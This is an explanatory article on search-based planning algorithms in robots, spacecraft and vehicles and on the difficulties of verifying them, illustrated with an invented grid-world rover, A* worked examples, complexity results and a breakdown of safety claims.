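# Search-based algorithms in autonomous systems and how to verify them

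## What search-based algorithms are and where autonomous systems use them

A search-based algorithm examines many candidate solutions and keeps one that meets a goal or scores well. The candidates may be discrete, such as the orders in which a delivery robot could visit five addresses, or numerical, such as the steering angles of a car over the next ten seconds. The search space is the set of all candidates the algorithm could examine. In autonomous systems (robots, spacecraft, aircraft and road vehicles that work without a person directing each step), the typical search-based component is a planner, a program that takes a model of the world, a starting state and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions or a path.

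Some autonomous machines don't need a planner. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso point out in their textbook *Automated Planning and Acting* (2016) that a vending machine or a driverless train does no planning, because its designers worked through the possible situations beforehand. The need for planning grows with the variety of tasks and surroundings. A Mars rover, for example, needs to plan because it meets situations its designers did not anticipate.

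### Between perception and control

In *MBSwE for Autonomous Systems with Reuse*, a NASA report on gaps in software assurance, Schumann and He (2020) describe a typical layered architecture. At the bottom, drivers and processing units read the sensors and filter the data. Above them, a behavioural layer contains feedback controllers, navigation and simple mode logic. At the top, a cognitive layer interprets the data through image understanding, sensor fusion and fault diagnosis, and passes the results to the components that make decisions. The behavioural layer then refines the resulting decisions and high-level plans and carries them out through the actuators. Search is mostly used in decision-making, after perception and before control, though the behavioural layer can also contain low-level path planners. A planner that runs after perception depends on its output, so even a correct search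 can return a path through a rock that the cameras missed.

Self-driving software is arranged in much the same way. *Planning component design*, part of the documentation for the open driving platform Autoware, describes a planning component that receives the map, the detected objects, the traffic light states and the vehicle's own motion. The component sends the controller a trajectory, usually 10 seconds long with a point every 0.1 seconds. Autoware's default planner relies heavily on rules, and users can replace it with a learned planner. Search is most useful where there are no lanes to follow, such as in a car park.

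Schumann and He treat search-based algorithms as a class separate from data-driven algorithms and neural networks, and they include both numerical optimisation and discrete search in it. Both kinds of program try candidates in a loop until some criterion holds, usually with no fixed limit on the number of rounds, even though finding the minimum of a function and finding a route through a maze have little mathematics in common. The open-ended loop and heavy memory use conflict with the rules for safety-critical software.

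*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), divides autonomous systems into symbolic ones and ones that rely on machine learning. It describes symbolic systems as often more transparent and easier to verify, but less scalable. A planner that searches an explicit model is symbolic. An engineer can read its model and replay its answer, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. Farrell and colleagues still consider the assurance of autonomous systems in general unresolved.

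### A rover with five sites to photograph

In a small invented example, a rover drives on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, has a battery with 21 levels (0 to 20) and must photograph five sites. Cells are labelled (column, row), counting from the south-west corner. Cell (1,1) holds a charging station, and boulders fill cells (3,1) and (2,2). Site A, one of the five, is in cell (3,2), just behind the boulders. Each action costs 1.

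| Action | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Move one cell north, south, east or west | The new cell is on the grid and has no boulder; battery at least 1 | The rover is in the new cell; battery falls by 1 |
| Photograph | The rover is at a site it has not yet photographed; battery at least 1 | The site counts as photographed; battery falls by 1 |
| Charge | The rover is in cell (1,1); battery below 20 | Battery rises to 20 |

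The table and the map together form the domain model, which describes the actions a planner can use, their conditions and their effects. Ghallab and colleagues define a planning problem as a domain model, an initial state and a goal. A solution is any sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state satisfying the goal, provided each action's conditions hold when that action starts.

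Each state in the rover problem specifies the rover's position, its battery level, and which sites it has photographed. There are 100 cells, 21 battery levels and 2⁵ = 32 combinations of sites photographed or not, which gives 100 × 21 × 32 = 67,200 states. This is an upper limit because it includes states with the rover on top of a boulder. A computer can go through all of them in a moment. But each additional site doubles the count, so adding ten more raises it to 68,812,800. Because the number of states grows so quickly, most planners try to find a solution without visiting the whole search space.

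### A* step by step

The best-known way of doing so is A* (read "A star"), which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael introduced in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968). A* treats states as the nodes of a graph and actions as the links between them. It ranks every node n that it reaches by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal. The sum f(n) therefore estimates the cost of a whole plan that passes through n. The algorithm has four steps:

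1. Mark the start as open and compute its f.
2. Pick the open node with the smallest f. If there is a tie, prefer a goal node.
3. If the node is a goal, stop, and read off the plan by following the links back to the start.
4. Otherwise close the node and generate its successors. Compute f for each and mark the new ones as open. Reopen a closed successor if the route just found to it is cheaper than the old one. Return to step 2.

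Suppose the rover is in cell (1,1) with a full battery and only needs to photograph site A. Let h be the number of cells to the site, ignoring boulders, plus 1 for the photograph. At the start, h = 3 + 1 = 4, so f = 4. The rover can go east to (2,1) or north to (1,2), and both have g = 1, h = 3 and f = 4. Suppose A* picks east. Boulders block the moves north and east from there, so the rover can only return to (1,1), with f = 2 + 4 = 6. This is a new state because the rover has less charge than before. The node at (1,2) still has f = 4, so A* picks it next. From there the route continues north to (1,3), where f = 2 + 4 = 6 as well. f stays at 6 through (2,3) and (3,3) to (3,2), where the rover takes the photograph, giving g = 6 and h = 0. A* stops there, with a plan of five moves and one photograph.

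That plan is guaranteed to have the lowest cost. Hart and colleagues proved that A* finds a lowest-cost path whenever h never exceeds the true remaining cost. The rover's h meets this condition because ignoring boulders can only make the trip look shorter. Hart and colleagues called an algorithm with this guarantee "admissible", but later writers, including Ghallab and colleagues, apply the word to the heuristic instead.

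For the proof, let C be the cost of the lowest-cost plan, and suppose A* is about to stop at a goal that costs more than C. Some node on the lowest-cost plan must still be open, with an exact g. Its h is not too high, so its f is at most C. The goal's f is greater than C, so step 2 would have picked this node first. The proof also requires every action to cost at least some fixed positive amount, because otherwise the search could go on forever along a chain of actions with ever smaller costs.

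If h overestimates the remaining cost, A* may not return the cheapest plan. The true remaining cost at (3,3) is 2, one move and a photograph. Suppose a bug makes h equal to 7 there. The node's f becomes 4 + 7 = 11, and A* leaves it on the open list while it explores a longer route through (3,4), (4,4), (4,3) and (4,2). It returns a plan of ten actions. The plan works, so someone would notice the error only if they knew that six actions were enough. If h overestimates by at most ε, the plan costs at most ε more than the cheapest one. Here h is 5 too high, and the plan is 4 actions too long.

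Using A* well therefore depends largely on choosing a good h. For the full problem with five sites, the number of sites left plus the distance to the farthest of them is admissible, because the rover must take at least that many pictures and travel at least that far. Setting h to zero everywhere is also admissible, but it gives the search no direction. If one of two admissible heuristics has higher values, A* never expands more nodes with that one (given the same rule for ties) and usually expands fewer. The main drawback of A* is its memory use, because it stores every state it visits.

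### Other ways of searching

Discrete search can also use a SAT solver, which looks for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, instead of exploring states one at a time. To find a plan, a program writes a formula that has a solution exactly when a plan of T steps exists, with a variable for every fact at every step. It starts with T at one and raises it until the solver finds a solution. For site A, the first formula with a solution is the one for six steps. Schumann and He list contingency planning and reasoning about the system's own health among the uses of this kind of discrete search.

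Temporal planning deals with actions that take time and may overlap. The Onboard Planner of NASA's Perseverance rover does this on Mars. Chien (2025) explains in *Trusted AI on Mars* that it has to schedule the activities scientists request, the heating that motors and instruments need before use, and the sleep periods that save the battery. To save computing time, it never backtracks, so once it has placed an activity in the schedule, it does not try another place for it in that round. It therefore explores far fewer candidates than a search that revisits its choices, but it may miss schedules that such a search would find.

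Positions and headings are continuous, so a motion planner cannot list them all. Sampling-based planners draw positions at random and connect them. The rapidly exploring random tree, or RRT, grows branches from the start towards random points until one reaches the goal. For driving in open areas such as car parks, Autoware's *freespace planning algorithms* provides both RRT*, a refined version of RRT, and Hybrid A*, a relative of A* for vehicles that cannot turn on the spot. According to its guidance, A* gives better paths but takes longer, and gets too slow when the goal is far away, while RRT can produce a messy path among complicated obstacles. Autoware's freespace planning node uses Hybrid A*.

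Numerical optimisation starts from a guess and adjusts it until the error falls below a threshold or the improvement stops. It is often used to plan a vehicle's trajectory. Model predictive control re-solves the optimisation problem at every time step and applies only the first part of each solution. *Motion Planning Under Various Constraints* (2021), an article on automatic parking by the self-driving company Tier IV, notes that nonlinear optimisation can handle the equations of motion and the constraints but needs a good feasible solution to start from.

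To get around this, researchers have proposed metaheuristics, among other approaches. These are general methods for improving candidate solutions without much knowledge of the problem. A genetic algorithm, for instance, keeps a population of candidate parking manoeuvres, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats. Tier IV lists genetic algorithms and particle swarms among the proposals in the literature, though the company went on to propose a different algorithm. The list is evidence of research interest, but little evidence of which algorithms park cars in practice.

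Finally, tree search under uncertainty is used when an action may have several outcomes or another agent may move next. It branches on the planner's choices and on what might follow each one. Monte Carlo tree search estimates each choice's value by simulating many random continuations. An unmanned aircraft could use it to decide when to turn away from another aircraft whose next manoeuvre is uncertain.

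### Searching on board and searching in advance

For most of the history of spaceflight, people on the ground built the plan and the spacecraft executed it, so the vehicle itself did no searching. Executing a plan requires only modest computing resources. Schumann and He give the example of PLEXIL, a NASA system for executing plans, whose engine is small and allocates no memory while it runs.

On Mars, the time an activity takes and the temperature of a motor are hard to predict, so planners on Earth overestimated and added margin. The rover then sat idle when activities finished faster than expected. Perseverance has scheduled its own activities since October 2023, using the Onboard Planner. The planner runs again when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails, or when one ends noticeably early or late. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026), the abstract of a later talk, calls it a "search-based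 AI system" and reports that by December 2025 it had worked through over 400 plans covering more than 700 Martian days and revised its schedule 16 times a day on average.

A designer can also run the search before deployment and store the result, as in ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a model with as many as 10 million states, each a combination of the aircraft's positions and velocities. Dynamic programming starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. For every earlier state, it computes the expected penalty for each advisory to the pilots (climb, descend, say nothing) and keeps the advisory with the lowest. This accounts for more trajectories than there are particles in the universe without listing any of them. The computation took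 about 10 minutes on a desktop computer in 2012 and produced a table of about 300 MB. In flight, the system only has to estimate the current state and look up the advisory, once per second.

Whether ACAS X still counts as search-based is partly a matter of judgment. Schumann and He classify it as data-driven because the aircraft carries a lookup table. The distinction matters for verification, since a lookup takes a short, predictable time and the table doesn't change while people examine it. However, a table is less flexible than a planner. The small rover could also carry a table. Storing the best action for each of its 67,200 states at one byte each would take about 67 kilobytes, or 69 megabytes with fifteen sites. But a single new boulder could make the table wrong, whereas an onboard planner would search again with the new map.

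### What counts as a right answer

A planner is sound if every answer it returns is valid. A planner that overlooked the boulders would be unsound, because it might return a four-action plan (east, east, north, take the picture) that drives the rover into a rock.

A search algorithm is complete if it finds an answer whenever one exists. Hill climbing, which always moves to the successor with the smallest h and never backtracks, is incomplete, as site A shows. East and north have the same h at the start. If the program breaks ties in favour of east, it enters the dead end, returns to the same tie, and moves back and forth between the two cells until the battery is empty. Charging would only restore the starting state, which the program has already visited, so it stops and reports that there is no plan, although one exists.

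An answer is optimal if no other answer has a lower cost. The ten-action plan from the faulty heuristic was valid but not optimal, which is often good enough. Greedy best-first search ranks nodes by h alone, giving up the guarantee of an optimal plan in exchange for speed. According to Ghallab and colleagues, it is the most common choice when a non-optimal plan is acceptable.

ENav, the path planner Perseverance uses to drive itself, shows that a planner can be sound without being optimal or complete. *MLNav* (Daftry, Abcouwer et al., 2022) describes how ENav builds a height map from stereo images and ranks a tree of candidate paths by estimated driving time, with a penalty for rough ground. It then runs a computationally demanding collision check on the paths in ranked order. Once it has found at least one safe path and used up a preset number of checks, it stops and takes the best safe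 path it has found. Every path it drives has passed the check, so its answers are as sound as the check and the height map. They need not be optimal, because ENav may miss a better path further down the list. ENav is also not complete, because on complex terrain it often finds no path where one exists, and operators on Earth have to drive the rover through manually. In simulation it succeeded in every run on benign terrain and in 69.9% of runs on complex terrain, though some of those failures may have been on ground with no safe path.

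Soundness, completeness and optimality are defined relative to the model and goal the planner received, so a planner can have all three even if the model or goal is wrong. Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that those requirements are the right ones. Chien reports that the Onboard Planner team did both, testing individual capabilities against the written requirements and holding rehearsals on a test bed, the last in August 2023, to validate the planner's use in real operations.

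The small rover illustrates this gap. Suppose the requirement is that the battery never drops below zero, and one site is in the far corner, at cell (10,10). Reaching it from the charging station and taking a photograph uses 19 of the 20 units of charge, 18 of them for moves. This plan is valid, and no other plan uses less charge. It would pass verification against the written requirement, but it leaves the rover 18 cells from the charger with one unit left. Validation should reveal that the operators also wanted the rover to return. With that requirement added, a correct planner has to report that no plan exists, because the round trip needs 37 units.

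## Why standard software verification falls short

Engineers who verify ordinary safety-critical software, such as a flight controller, first restrict how programmers write the code so that people and tools can analyse it. They then determine how long each part can run and test until they have exercised the whole program. Search algorithms are poorly suited to all three steps. Schumann and He attribute this to several traits, including loops without a fixed limit, memory allocated during the run, randomness, partial answers and local optima.

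### Loops and memory without a fixed limit

Ten rules for safety-critical C programs, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in 2006, are a good example of the restrictions. One rule requires every loop to have a fixed upper limit on its iterations, which a checking tool must be able to prove without running the program. Another forbids allocating memory after start-up, and a third bans recursion, where a function calls itself. A planner can easily follow most of the other rules, such as the limit of about 60 lines per function, but these three conflict with the usual way of writing a search. The main loop of A* runs until it reaches a goal or has no open nodes left, its store of states grows as it runs, and programmers usually write depth-first search as a recursive function.

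The loop rule matters because of worst-case execution time, the longest a piece of software can take on any permitted input. Control software runs in cycles, and in Schumann and He's example of 80 cycles per second, a component has at most 12.5 milliseconds per cycle. If it overruns, the resulting errors can be dangerous and hard to detect.

No method can compute an upper limit on the running time of every program. *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008) explains that such a method would also solve the halting problem, but no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Real-time programmers avoid this difficulty by limiting how many times each loop can repeat and how deep any recursion can go. An optimiser's main loop has no such limit, so the number of rounds is unknown even if the time for each round is known.

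Engineers can also run the program on test cases and record the longest time. Wilhelm and colleagues describe this as the common method in most of industry at the time, and warn that it generally underestimates the worst case. Search makes the underestimate worse, because two inputs that look alike can require very different amounts of exploration. A planner that answered within 10 milliseconds in every test could need minutes when a new obstacle blocks the obvious route.

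Memory raises similar problems. Brat and Jonsson, in *Challenges in verification and validation of autonomous systems for space exploration*, describe the conservative practice in embedded software, where a program reserves a pool of memory when it starts and allocates no more, which bounds its memory use. Programmers therefore prefer fixed-size arrays to lists that grow. But a planner's plans and open nodes are naturally lists and trees whose final size is unknown in advance. The search can run out of memory halfway through on an input that is harder than any in the tests. Programmers can also forget to release memory, or mistakenly use it after releasing it. A slow leak may not show until the system has run for days.

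Static analysers look for such mistakes in code without running it, but Brat and Jonsson report that these tools have difficulty with lists and trees, partly because these data structures can grow without limit. At the time, researchers had found workable simplifications only for some kinds of list.

### Randomness, partial answers and local optima

Randomness makes tests hard to repeat. It can come from a random number generator, or from parallel threads that finish in a different order each time. In the rover problem, hill climbing meets a tie between east and north at the start, and further ties at (1,2) and (1,3). If the program breaks each tie at random, the rover photographs site A in about 71% of runs, and in the rest it wanders until the battery is too low. A tester who runs the program three times has a 36% chance of seeing no failures.

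The Remote Agent was the first artificially intelligent agent to control a NASA spacecraft, Deep Space 1, and its planner used random numbers to choose between options during the search. A pseudo-random generator produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed, so testers can repeat a failed run. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) treats the seed as another test input. The testers tried three seeds, but the seed could be any integer, so nearly all the possible runs went untested.

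Anytime algorithms can be stopped early and return the best answer found so far. This helps them meet deadlines, but makes the correct output harder to define. An ordinary test compares the output with an expected value, but an anytime algorithm's output also depends on how much time it had, so the same input can give a good path on a fast desktop computer and a poor one on a spacecraft's slower processor. Schumann and He point out that someone has to study whether the partial answer is good enough to use. With some numerical optimisers, it may not even be valid, because an early round can produce a trajectory that passes through an obstacle.

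A local optimum is an answer that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. Suppose an optimiser plans a car's path around a parked truck, starting from a guess that passes on the left. It can smooth and shorten that path, but small adjustments can't move it to the right-hand side, where the best route may be, because the paths in between hit the truck. Checking the result against its specification doesn't reliably catch this failure. If the specification asks for the shortest path, a tester usually doesn't know how long that is, and the program's own stopping test also passes at a local optimum, so a somewhat worse path looks like a normal answer.

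### What code coverage leaves out

Testers of safety-critical software measure how much of the code their tests exercise. One of the strictest measures is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation standards require for the most critical software. Tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the rover's move, this takes four tests: one where only the edge of the grid prevents the move, one where only a boulder does, one where only an empty battery does, and one where the move goes ahead.

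A map of a few cells is enough for all of these tests. The rest of A* is a short loop, which a handful of small problems will also exercise. The tests could then reach 100% coverage without the planner ever solving a problem of realistic size.

Errors in the domain model don't affect coverage, because the search code stays the same. Suppose someone types 0 instead of 1 for the units of charge a photograph uses. Starting from (1,1) with 18 units of charge, the planner now returns a plan to make 18 moves to (10,10) and take a photograph. The real rover arrives with an empty battery and cannot take the picture.

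Schumann and He make this argument mainly about neural networks, where complete MC/DC coverage gives no information about the quality of the results. They group the graph-based algorithms used in planning and SAT solving with neural networks, because there too the data determine what a simple program does. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can read a planner's model. Code coverage also helps find crashes in the search code. But testers lack a measure of how well they have covered the combinations of model, starting state and goal. In 2000, Smith and colleagues knew of no such measure designed for planners and had to choose test cases using their own informal one.

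### How hard planning is in the worst case

Even a better-written search program would face limits that come from the planning problem itself. The standard results on these limits use STRIPS, a simple planning language. A STRIPS state is a set of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and postconditions, the facts it makes true or false. The rover problem needs 126 facts, one for each of the 100 cells, 21 battery levels and five sites. Moving from (1,1) to (1,2) with a full battery has two preconditions (the position and the battery level) and four postconditions, because the old position and level become false and the new ones become true.

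Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input (as its square or cube, say), however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, so an algorithm that solved every STRIPS problem in polynomial time would make every problem in PSPACE solvable in polynomial time. Computer scientists generally assume that no such algorithm exists.

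The proof has two parts. The first shows that planning needs only polynomial memory. With n facts there are 2ⁿ states, and a shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ actions because it never visits the same state twice; any loop could be cut out. To find out whether at most N actions lead from one state to another, a program can try every state as the halfway point and check whether each half can be done in at most N/2 actions, using the same method. Starting from N = 2ⁿ, it halves N about n times and stores only one halfway point for each halving, so it uses little memory, though it takes an enormous amount of time.

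For the second half, Bylander expressed the computation of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, as a planning problem. The facts describe the machine's memory, and three actions carry out each of its steps. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input, so anything a computer can decide within polynomial memory can be posed as a planning problem.

Simpler actions don't make the problem much easier. It stays PSPACE-complete even if no action has more than two preconditions and two postconditions, which makes each action simpler than a single move of the rover. When actions are limited to one of each, Bylander could only show that the problem is NP-hard, a weaker kind of hardness. The exact difficulty of that case was still open when Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) published *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*. Bylander did find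 some easy cases, such as actions without any preconditions, but few real machines have actions like that.

Even the shortest plan can be extremely long. For example, a planner may need to turn on every switch in a row of n switches that all start off. An action can turn on a switch only if every switch before it is already on, and it turns those earlier switches off again. Only one action is possible at each step, and the switch settings follow the order of the binary numbers. Reaching the goal takes 2ⁿ − 1 actions, which is 1,023 for ten switches and 1,048,575 for twenty. No planner can write out such a plan quickly, however good its heuristic.

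Finding a path for a robot's body is hard in the same way. Reif showed in 1979 that the general problem is at least as hard as anything in PSPACE, as *Lower bounds for motion planning* (LaValle, 2020) recounts. His proof uses a robot with many jointed parts whose movements through a system of tunnels simulate a computer. Canny later proved that the problem is in PSPACE, which makes it PSPACE-complete. Even a puzzle on a grid can be this hard. In Push-1, an agent must cross a board by pushing blocks one at a time. *Push-1 is PSPACE-complete, and the automated verification of motion planning gadgets* (DeStefano and Liang, 2025) settled the puzzle's complexity after several decades and formally verified the constructions used in the proof.

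These theorems describe the worst case as problems grow without limit, so they reveal little about any one vehicle. Reif's robot needs more and more joints, whereas a car on a flat surface always has just a position and a heading. LaValle also warns against assuming that a problem solvable in polynomial time must be easy to solve. Capping the number of dimensions at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ formally makes motion planning solvable in polynomial time, but this has no practical use. Typical problems can be much easier than the worst ones, and Bylander cites his own finding that most planning problems are efficiently solvable under certain assumptions about their distribution. His result doesn't establish whether the problems of a real mission resemble that distribution.

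### Checking a plan and ruling one out

Checking a plan is far easier than finding one. A program starts from the initial state, confirms that the first action's conditions hold, applies its effects, and repeats this for each remaining action. A plan of 15 actions takes 15 such steps and a final check that the goal is met, whether the search space has a thousand states or a trillion. The time is proportional to the length of the plan, so the million-step plan for the switches would still take a million steps to check.

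When a planner reports that no plan exists, the result can't be checked by replaying a plan. Confirming it means showing that every possible sequence of actions fails, which may require going through every state the system can reach. A correct report of failure also looks the same as the false one that hill climbing gave for site A.

Sometimes a short argument can replace the exhaustive search. If each move uses one unit of charge, a rover with 9 units cannot reach a charger 10 moves away, and we can see this without listing its routes. A planner can output such an argument as a certificate for an independent checker to verify. But some unsolvable problems have no short certificate, unless PSPACE problems are much easier than computer scientists believe.

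A claim that a plan is optimal is similar, because it means that no plan has a lower cost. In their lecture notes *Planning and Optimization*, Helmert and Röger (2025) state the theorem that deciding whether a plan exists within a given cost is also PSPACE-complete. Replaying a plan cannot show that it is optimal, as the ten-action plan for site A illustrated.

Edelkamp and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in tiny planning problems. They asked how long a shortest plan can get when each action has one precondition and one effect. With six facts, they found a problem whose shortest plan has 39 actions. A computer can confirm this almost instantly because there are only 64 states. A SAT solver took about two weeks on one processor core to show that no other set of such actions requires a longer plan.

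A planner with a time limit has a third possible result, which is that it runs out of time before it finds a plan or shows that none exists. Smith and colleagues wrote that, because the search space grows exponentially, there will always be solvable inputs that the planner cannot solve in time. Their more modest aim for testing was therefore to show that the planner finishes on all the most likely inputs and on a high proportion of the others.

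### A change of one battery unit

Testing relies on inferring how a system will behave in untested cases from how it behaved in tested ones. If a cruise control works at 100 and 110 kilometres per hour, engineers have some reason to expect it to work at 105, because its output changes gradually with its input. This inference is weaker for a planner, because a small change in input can change its output abruptly.

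Suppose the rover is in cell (8,2) and has two sites left to photograph, site A at (3,2) and site B at (8,6). The cheapest plan depends on the battery level at the start:

| Battery at the start | Cheapest plan | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 20 | Photograph B, then A | 15 |
| 11 to 14 | Photograph A, charge, photograph B | 25 |
| 10 | Charge, photograph A, then B | 27 |
| 0 to 9 | No plan exists | – |

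With 15 units the rover sets off north, visits B first and never charges. With 14 it cannot complete that tour, so it heads west, visits the sites in the opposite order and charges between them. This plan takes 25 actions, ten more than the first. A tester who tries levels 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 will never see it, and would miss any bug that appears only when the rover charges between two sites. A small measurement error can also make the plan fail. If the gauge reads 15 when the true level is 14, the rover photographs B, drives to A and runs out of battery there before it can photograph A.

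In this example one could test all 21 levels, but real planners have many inputs, some continuous, and the boundaries between plans depend on several inputs at once. Smith and colleagues describe a bug in the Remote Agent planner that appeared only for particular combinations of three durations: the time to start the engine, the time until the next navigation window, and the time to turn towards the first asteroid. They found it by luck. They could have used an equation relating the three durations to choose which values to test, but testers who choose values by intuition are likely to miss such a combination.

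### Which obstacles engineering can remove

Some of these obstacles can be removed at the expense of some speed and flexibility. A programmer can reserve all the memory at start-up, replace recursion with a loop, fix the random seed and run the search in a single thread. A useful measure of how well tests cover a model and its inputs also seems achievable with enough effort, since nothing in the theory rules it out.

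The main loop is easy to limit when the problem is small. With the admissible heuristic from the first section for all five sites, A* never reopens a state, because no action lowers the estimate by more than the action's cost. The loop therefore runs at most once for each of the 67,200 states. At 16 bytes per state, the search needs about 1.1 megabytes. A programmer could fix both limits in advance, and the planner would still find a plan whenever one exists.

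With fifteen sites, the same guarantee takes 68.8 million rounds and 1.1 gigabytes. The programmer can set a lower limit and obey the coding rules, but the planner may then give up on problems that have a solution. Faster hardware allows only a few more sites. If the usual assumption about PSPACE is right, no general planner can be both complete and fast on every problem. A project can still narrow the range of problems, or accept that the planner will sometimes fail to find an answer.

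Local optima are an intermediate case. In a convex problem, where the cost function and constraints have a suitably simple shape, every local optimum is also the best answer overall. Engineers can sometimes restate a problem in this form, but the problem with the car and the truck is harder to restate because going left and going right are separate options.

Every correct and optimal planner has to switch plans between 14 and 15 units of battery, regardless of its implementation. A safety margin of three units would move the switch to between 17 and 18, and the tests would have to find it there.

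## Setting the requirements and choosing the evidence

An engineer cannot check the requirement "the planner must be safe", because no test result or proof would settle whether a planner meets it. Schumann and He give a similar example, in which a damaged vehicle's battery voltage must not fall below 10 volts "in all unforeseen circumstances". The voltage limit is precise, but engineers cannot write tests for circumstances they have not foreseen.

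A target accident rate is clearer but takes a long time to check directly. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate, a fleet needs about three million hours without an accident to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving eight hours a day would take about ten years, and they would be on the road unverified throughout. For conventional systems, engineers work backwards from the target to the reliability that each sensor, actuator and controller needs. Leahy and colleagues expect this practice to change for systems that plan their own actions, and they call for research on how to verify that the smaller requirements together satisfy the larger one.

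### Six claims about a planner

For a search-based planner, "safe" can be split into six claims:

1. The model is right, meaning that it describes the machine and its surroundings closely enough for plans to work.
2. Each answer is valid: every plan obeys the model and reaches the goal.
3. An answer arrives in time, within a stated deadline and memory limit.
4. A refusal is justified: when the planner reports that no plan exists, none does.
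5. Quality stays within a stated bound, such as 10% above the lowest possible cost.
6. A safe action exists when the search fails.

A planner can satisfy some of these claims and fail others. A program that answers "no plan" to every problem never returns an invalid plan and never misses a deadline, but most of its refusals are wrong. Farrell and colleagues distinguish safety, which means that something bad never happens, from liveness, which means that something good eventually does. The program that always refuses may be safe, but it fails the liveness requirement that the rover eventually takes a photograph.

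The same failure can be more serious for one vehicle than another. A false refusal reduces the science a parked rover can do, but it could be fatal for an aircraft if the search missed the only manoeuvre that would have avoided a collision. Poor plan quality usually only reduces efficiency, unless the cost measures something like how close a robot passes to people. The requirements therefore need to state the consequence of each claim failing, because that determines how much evidence the claim needs.

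"The model is right" also needs more exact wording, since no model matches the world completely. Often only errors in one direction are dangerous. The rover may get stranded if its model understates the charge a move uses, whereas overstating it only makes the rover skip some sites it could have reached. A checkable version is that no move ever uses more than one unit of charge.

The claims also need to state the conditions under which they apply. Car makers design an automated driving function for a set of conditions called its operational design domain, which typically includes the types of road, the weather and the time of day. For a planner, it makes sense to add the size of the problem, because one that meets its deadline for five sites may miss it for fifteen.

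The requirements should also make the planner report "no plan exists" and "no plan found in time" as separate results. Otherwise an operator may mistake a time-out for proof that the task is impossible.

The safe action is often the hardest of the six to specify. Leahy and colleagues describe a monitor that detects that a car's brakes have become weaker. Detecting the fault does not determine whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions. They note that researchers have done less work on what a system should do when it can no longer achieve the desired behaviour. The example rover can stand still, because in its model only actions use charge, but stopping is not an adequate safe action for a car in a tunnel or an aircraft in flight.

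### The model, the program, the answers and the running system

Evidence for these claims can come from examining four different things.

Verifying the domain model can show that a property holds for every plan the model allows. A model checker, for example, explores all the states the model can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule, such as a state where a rover has run out of charge away from its charger. If it finds none, no correct planner using that model can produce a plan that breaks the rule. This doesn't show that the planner is correct or that the real rover behaves like the model.

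Model checking is by far the most common formal approach in robotics research. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, found it in 130 of the 181 papers they surveyed, compared with 24 for runtime verification and 18 for theorem proving. These counts reflect what researchers try, which may differ from what catches the most faults in practice. The model being checked is often an abstraction that engineers wrote for verification, so a result about it applies to the system only if the abstraction kept everything relevant. A planner's domain model has an advantage here because the planner reasons on that same file.

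Verifying the program means showing that the search code meets its requirements for every permitted model, starting state and goal. A proof of soundness covers every plan the program will ever return, including plans for future maps. Proofs of completeness and of a time limit can support the claims about refusals and deadlines. But a correct program can still return a bad plan if the model is wrong, and a proof about source code doesn't cover faults in the compiler or the processor.

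Verifying each answer takes much less work than verifying the search program. A small checker replays the plan, so the engineer doesn't have to trust the program that found it. However, the result applies only to that plan. If the planner returns only invalid plans, the checker will reject them all and the rover will get nothing done. Replay also cannot confirm a planner's report that no plan exists.

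Verifying the running system means comparing what happens with what the plan predicted. The model predicts that the rover will have 14 units of charge after driving from the charger to site A and photographing it. If the gauge then reads 12, something in the model or the rover is wrong. Of the four methods, only this one involves the real wheels, battery and ground. But it detects a problem only after the problem has begun, and only if a sensor can register it. The cause may also be unclear. Leahy and colleagues point out that current monitoring methods are not designed to tell whether a system has left the conditions it was built for or whether its model misdescribed those conditions from the start.

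### The rover's claims and what they assume

Suppose the operators of the example rover add the rule from the first section that it must always be able to return to the charging station. Site B, in cell (8,6), is then out of reach, because the round trip with a photograph needs 25 units of charge. A planner that must include all five sites therefore has to refuse. The operators have to specify in the requirements whether they want a refusal or a plan for as many sites as possible.

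| Claim | Method | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Model: no action uses more than one unit of charge, and the map shows every boulder | Measure the charge used on test ground and compare the rover's maps with a survey | The mission's terrain resembles the test ground |
| Validity: every plan obeys the model, reaches the goal and always leaves enough charge to return | Replay each plan on the model before driving | The model is right and the replay program is correct |
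| Time: the planner answers within 2 seconds | Cap the main loop at 67,200 rounds and show that each takes at most 20 microseconds, about 1.3 seconds in all | The limit per round holds on the rover's own processor |
| Refusal: the planner reports "no plan" only when none exists | Have a second program explore every state the rover can reach | The model is right and the two programs don't share an error |
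| Quality: a plan has at most two actions more than the cheapest | Compare its cost with the heuristic's value at the start, which is never above the lowest cost | The heuristic never overestimates, and the number of actions is what the operators care about |
| Fallback: the rover can always stop, and can drive back to the charger | Before each action, check that enough charge will remain for the return route | Standing still is harmless, the route stays clear and the gauge is accurate |

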